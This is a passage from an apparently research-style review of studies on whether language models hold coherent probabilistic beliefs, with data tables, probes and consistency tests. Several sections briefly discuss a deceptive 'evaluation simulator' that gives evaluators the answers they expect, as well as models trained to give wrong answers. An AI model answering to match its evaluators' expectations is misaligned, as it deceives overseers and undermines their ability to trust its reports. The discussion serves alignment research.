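Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, applied it to seven recent models. In one problem, three sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. One source, a newspaper, may be careful or careless, and the numbers in the problem imply a probability of 0.258 that it is careful. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked each model for the overall probability and for the probabilities used to calculate it, each in a separate conversation so that the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

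He measured the gap between the direct answer and the one computed from the parts in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also asked some questions in three different wordings, to separate gaps that persist from random variation between answers. The last two columns show how far the direct answer was from the truth when the gap was at most 0.1 and when it was above 0.5:

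| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Error, small gap | Error, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 1.68 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

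The average gap varies about 4.5-fold between models and is less than two percentage points for the two most coherent. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but most of GLM's comes from variation between wordings, which averaging several answers would reduce. More of Gemini's persists across wordings. The persistent gap gives extra weight to large violations, which is why DeepSeek's exceeds its average gap. Longer reasoning didn't make a model more coherent. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900.

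A violation by DeepSeek V4-Pro shows how a model can get every part right and the whole wrong. The text gives a table of 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line. Technicians had charged some slowly and others fast:

| Line | Slow, kept capacity | Slow, lost capacity | Fast, kept capacity | Fast, lost capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 110 | 29 | 3 | 20 |
| Newer | 22 | 35 | 36 | 45 |

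DeepSeek had to estimate how likely a battery chosen at random from the two lines would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. It correctly said that 54% of the batteries came from the older line and 46% from the newer one. It also gave the right rates of keeping capacity under slow charging, 110/139 = 0.791 for the older line and 22/57 = 0.386 for the newer. Together these imply an answer of 0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605. But DeepSeek's direct answer was 0.6735, which is 0.30 higher in log-odds. This answer equals 132/196, the share of the slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity. It is too high for a battery chosen from both lines because most of the slowly charged batteries came from the older line, which did better under slow charging.

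Slips like this were rare in problems that stated every number. The gaps were largest in problems that used words such as "usually" and asked about claims with several linked parts. In those problems, the average gap was 0.80 for Claude Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini.

In every model, answers with larger gaps also tended to be less accurate, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Answers with large gaps had between 2.2 and 4.8 times the error of those with small ones, though GPT had only two large gaps and Opus only four. This is partly arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same probability differ by 0.5, at least one of them is off by 0.25 or more. The gap doesn't show which estimate is less accurate. When the two differed widely, the one computed from the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Claude Haiku.

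A small gap is less informative because both estimates can share an error. Even answers with small gaps were off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average. Some of that error may only reflect how the models turned words like "usually" into numbers.

### Two readings of one model

A researcher also has to decide how to read a probability from a model. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a commercial model that answers a question with a probability instead of text. They used 160 short problems with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies; for instance, one sentence might support a second, contradict it or do neither. They asked both models whether each label was correct and, separately, whether it was not correct. The two probabilities should sum to 1.

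Jev's probabilities missed by 0.064 on average. Li and colleagues measured Qwen's probabilities both from the chance that its first token would be "yes" or "no" and by asking it to write a number. The first-token probabilities missed by 0.293 and the written ones by 0.122. The errors also went in opposite directions, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should total 1, but the first-token ones totaled about 0.74 and the written ones about 1.05. Using first-token probabilities and a cutoff of 0.5, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

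Both readings came from the same weights and questions, so a researcher who says Qwen has incoherent beliefs has to explain which reading, if either, is its credence. The incoherence may come from how the model turns an internal state into one kind of answer. Jev wasn't fully coherent either. Its violations were about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce, and its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average.

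A system that always answers close to 0 or 1 can also look more coherent than it is, because it can rarely make moderate errors. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on pairs where Jev's probabilities were similar to those from Qwen's first-token reading, and Jev was still more coherent.

### One number behind many answers

People violate the probability axioms too, and we still explain much of their behavior by their beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, therefore ask whether a single number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, can predict its answers to many different questions about the same case.

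The models judged 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social-science experiment would have the higher average result. For every case, a model answered 16 prompts, estimating how likely the event was in three and making a decision in the other 13.

Many of the decisions were equivalent for someone who wants the best expected result. One prompt might contain an instruction to act if the probability is above 33.3%. Another might describe a bet that wins 2 points if the event occurs and loses 1 if it doesn't, and a third might describe a choice in which a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. A model with a credence of 0.4 should act in all three, and one with a credence of 0.25 should act in none.

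Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has a hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, and that the chance of choosing action j depends on it as follows:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0.

The logit is the log-odds, and αⱼ and βⱼ are fitted for each prompt. Because βⱼ must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely. Without a restriction like this, one number could encode any pattern of answers. The researchers infer z for a new case from some of the answers and use it to predict the rest.

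This worked well for the most capable of the nine models, which scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a version of AUROC that also covers answers on a scale (guessing gives 0.5). The predictions remained accurate for kinds of decision and subject areas that the researchers hadn't used for fitting. Giving z a second dimension didn't noticeably improve them. Weaker models were less predictable, and their choices changed more with the framing. For example, they often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the prompt described the choice as a bet.

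Researchers may not need all 16 answers to estimate z. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the improvement in prediction over guessing that came from using all the other answers. For example, if guessing scored 0.50, all the other answers scored 0.90, and the stated probability alone scored 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%.

On an interpretationist view, this is direct evidence of belief, because having a belief just means being predictable in this way. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The difficulty for this report is that the results don't establish what z is a degree of belief *in*. Suppose a model answered every question about a patient by estimating what a typical doctor would conclude. One number would still predict all 16 answers, and the model's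 stated probability would still summarise that number well. An evaluation simulator can therefore pass this test as easily as an honest model.

It also matters whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation with it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times, then asked several times for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers for a given case. The weights alone don't determine such a belief, since two conversations with the same model can reach different conclusions. This complicates tests like Potash's, which compare answers from separate conversations. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 for a statement in one conversation and 0.6 for its negation in another, each conversation might still be coherent on its own.

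### When looking inside helps

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examines what a probe adds to behavioural evidence, using 1,200 logic problems. Half of the conclusions followed from their premises, and the other half contained one edit that made them invalid. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet a linear probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, even on kinds of argument the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

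Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was visible in the model's output. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the model's score for "no" as the next word from its score for "yes". This margin alone distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. Suppose the margin is about 4 for valid conclusions and 2 for invalid ones. The model answers "yes" whenever the margin is above 0, so it always answers "yes". Moving the cutoff to 3 would separate the two groups. When the researchers fitted a new cutoff on some kinds of argument and applied it to another, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

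The advantage of the probe over the margin shrank as models grew:

| Model | Free answers, accuracy | Margin, AUROC | Probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's mainly because 113 of them contained neither "yes" nor "no".

Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are no better than guesses. If the margin ranks the statements well, the model only needs a different cutoff. If a probe succeeds where the margin fails, the model computes the answer without expressing it. If both fail, there may be nothing to find. The 0.6B model came close to this last case when asked where an ant would end up after four to six moves, where the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58.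 With two or three moves, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70, so the probe recovered something that the output mostly lacked.

The probe's success on the logic problems also overstates how much the model had worked out from the premises. A probe fitted without the premises still scored 0.82, compared with 0.96 when the model could read them, because many of the edited conclusions were implausible on their own. The gap was much larger (0.59 versus 0.92) when the edit only swapped who did what, leaving a plausible sentence.

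These models had at most eight billion parameters and were tested on artificial tasks, and nobody had trained them to hide anything. Mallen and colleagues' quirky models, which had learned to give Bob's wrong answers, are closer to the case that worries developers. If a system gives a false answer because its evaluators expect that answer, its output scores will also be higher for that answer, so changing the cutoff won't help. A probe might help, if the developer could be sure that it tracked whether an answer was true rather than whether she would approve of it.

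### Mistakes that fit together

Correct answers reveal little about how a model represents a subject, because they can agree with each other just by being true. Mistakes reveal more. Suppose a town was founded in 1820, but a model gives the date as 1850. If the model also answers that the town was 50 years old in 1900 and is younger than a neighbour founded in 1840, one mistaken date explains all three answers. If it instead answers that the town was 80 years old in 1900, it seems to draw on different information for different questions.

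In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, a study presented in 2025, Wolfram and Schein applied this idea to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model for much of 2024. The model made the same mistakes when they changed a prompt's wording or language, so the mistakes weren't caused by particular phrasing. But its answers were often inconsistent across substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. They conclude that the model's answers may not reflect a single world model.

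GPT-4o is now an old model, and Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that more capable models give more coherent answers across different kinds of question. But the prompts Smolin and Wilder used described a case and asked for judgments about it, while a fact such as the town's age has to come from the model's weights. A model could judge a described case coherently and still store conflicting versions of such a fact in different places.

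Consistent mistakes can also help rule out the evaluation simulator. If a developer knows that the town dates from 1820, a model that accurately predicted her opinion would answer 1820. A model that keeps answering 1850, and works out the town's age from that date, isn't giving her opinion, so the mistake is better evidence of what the model takes to be true than any number of correct answers. The model could still be repeating someone else's mistake, such as one in a popular guidebook. The method also wouldn't help with a question the developer can't answer herself, because she can recognise the mistake only if she knows the date.
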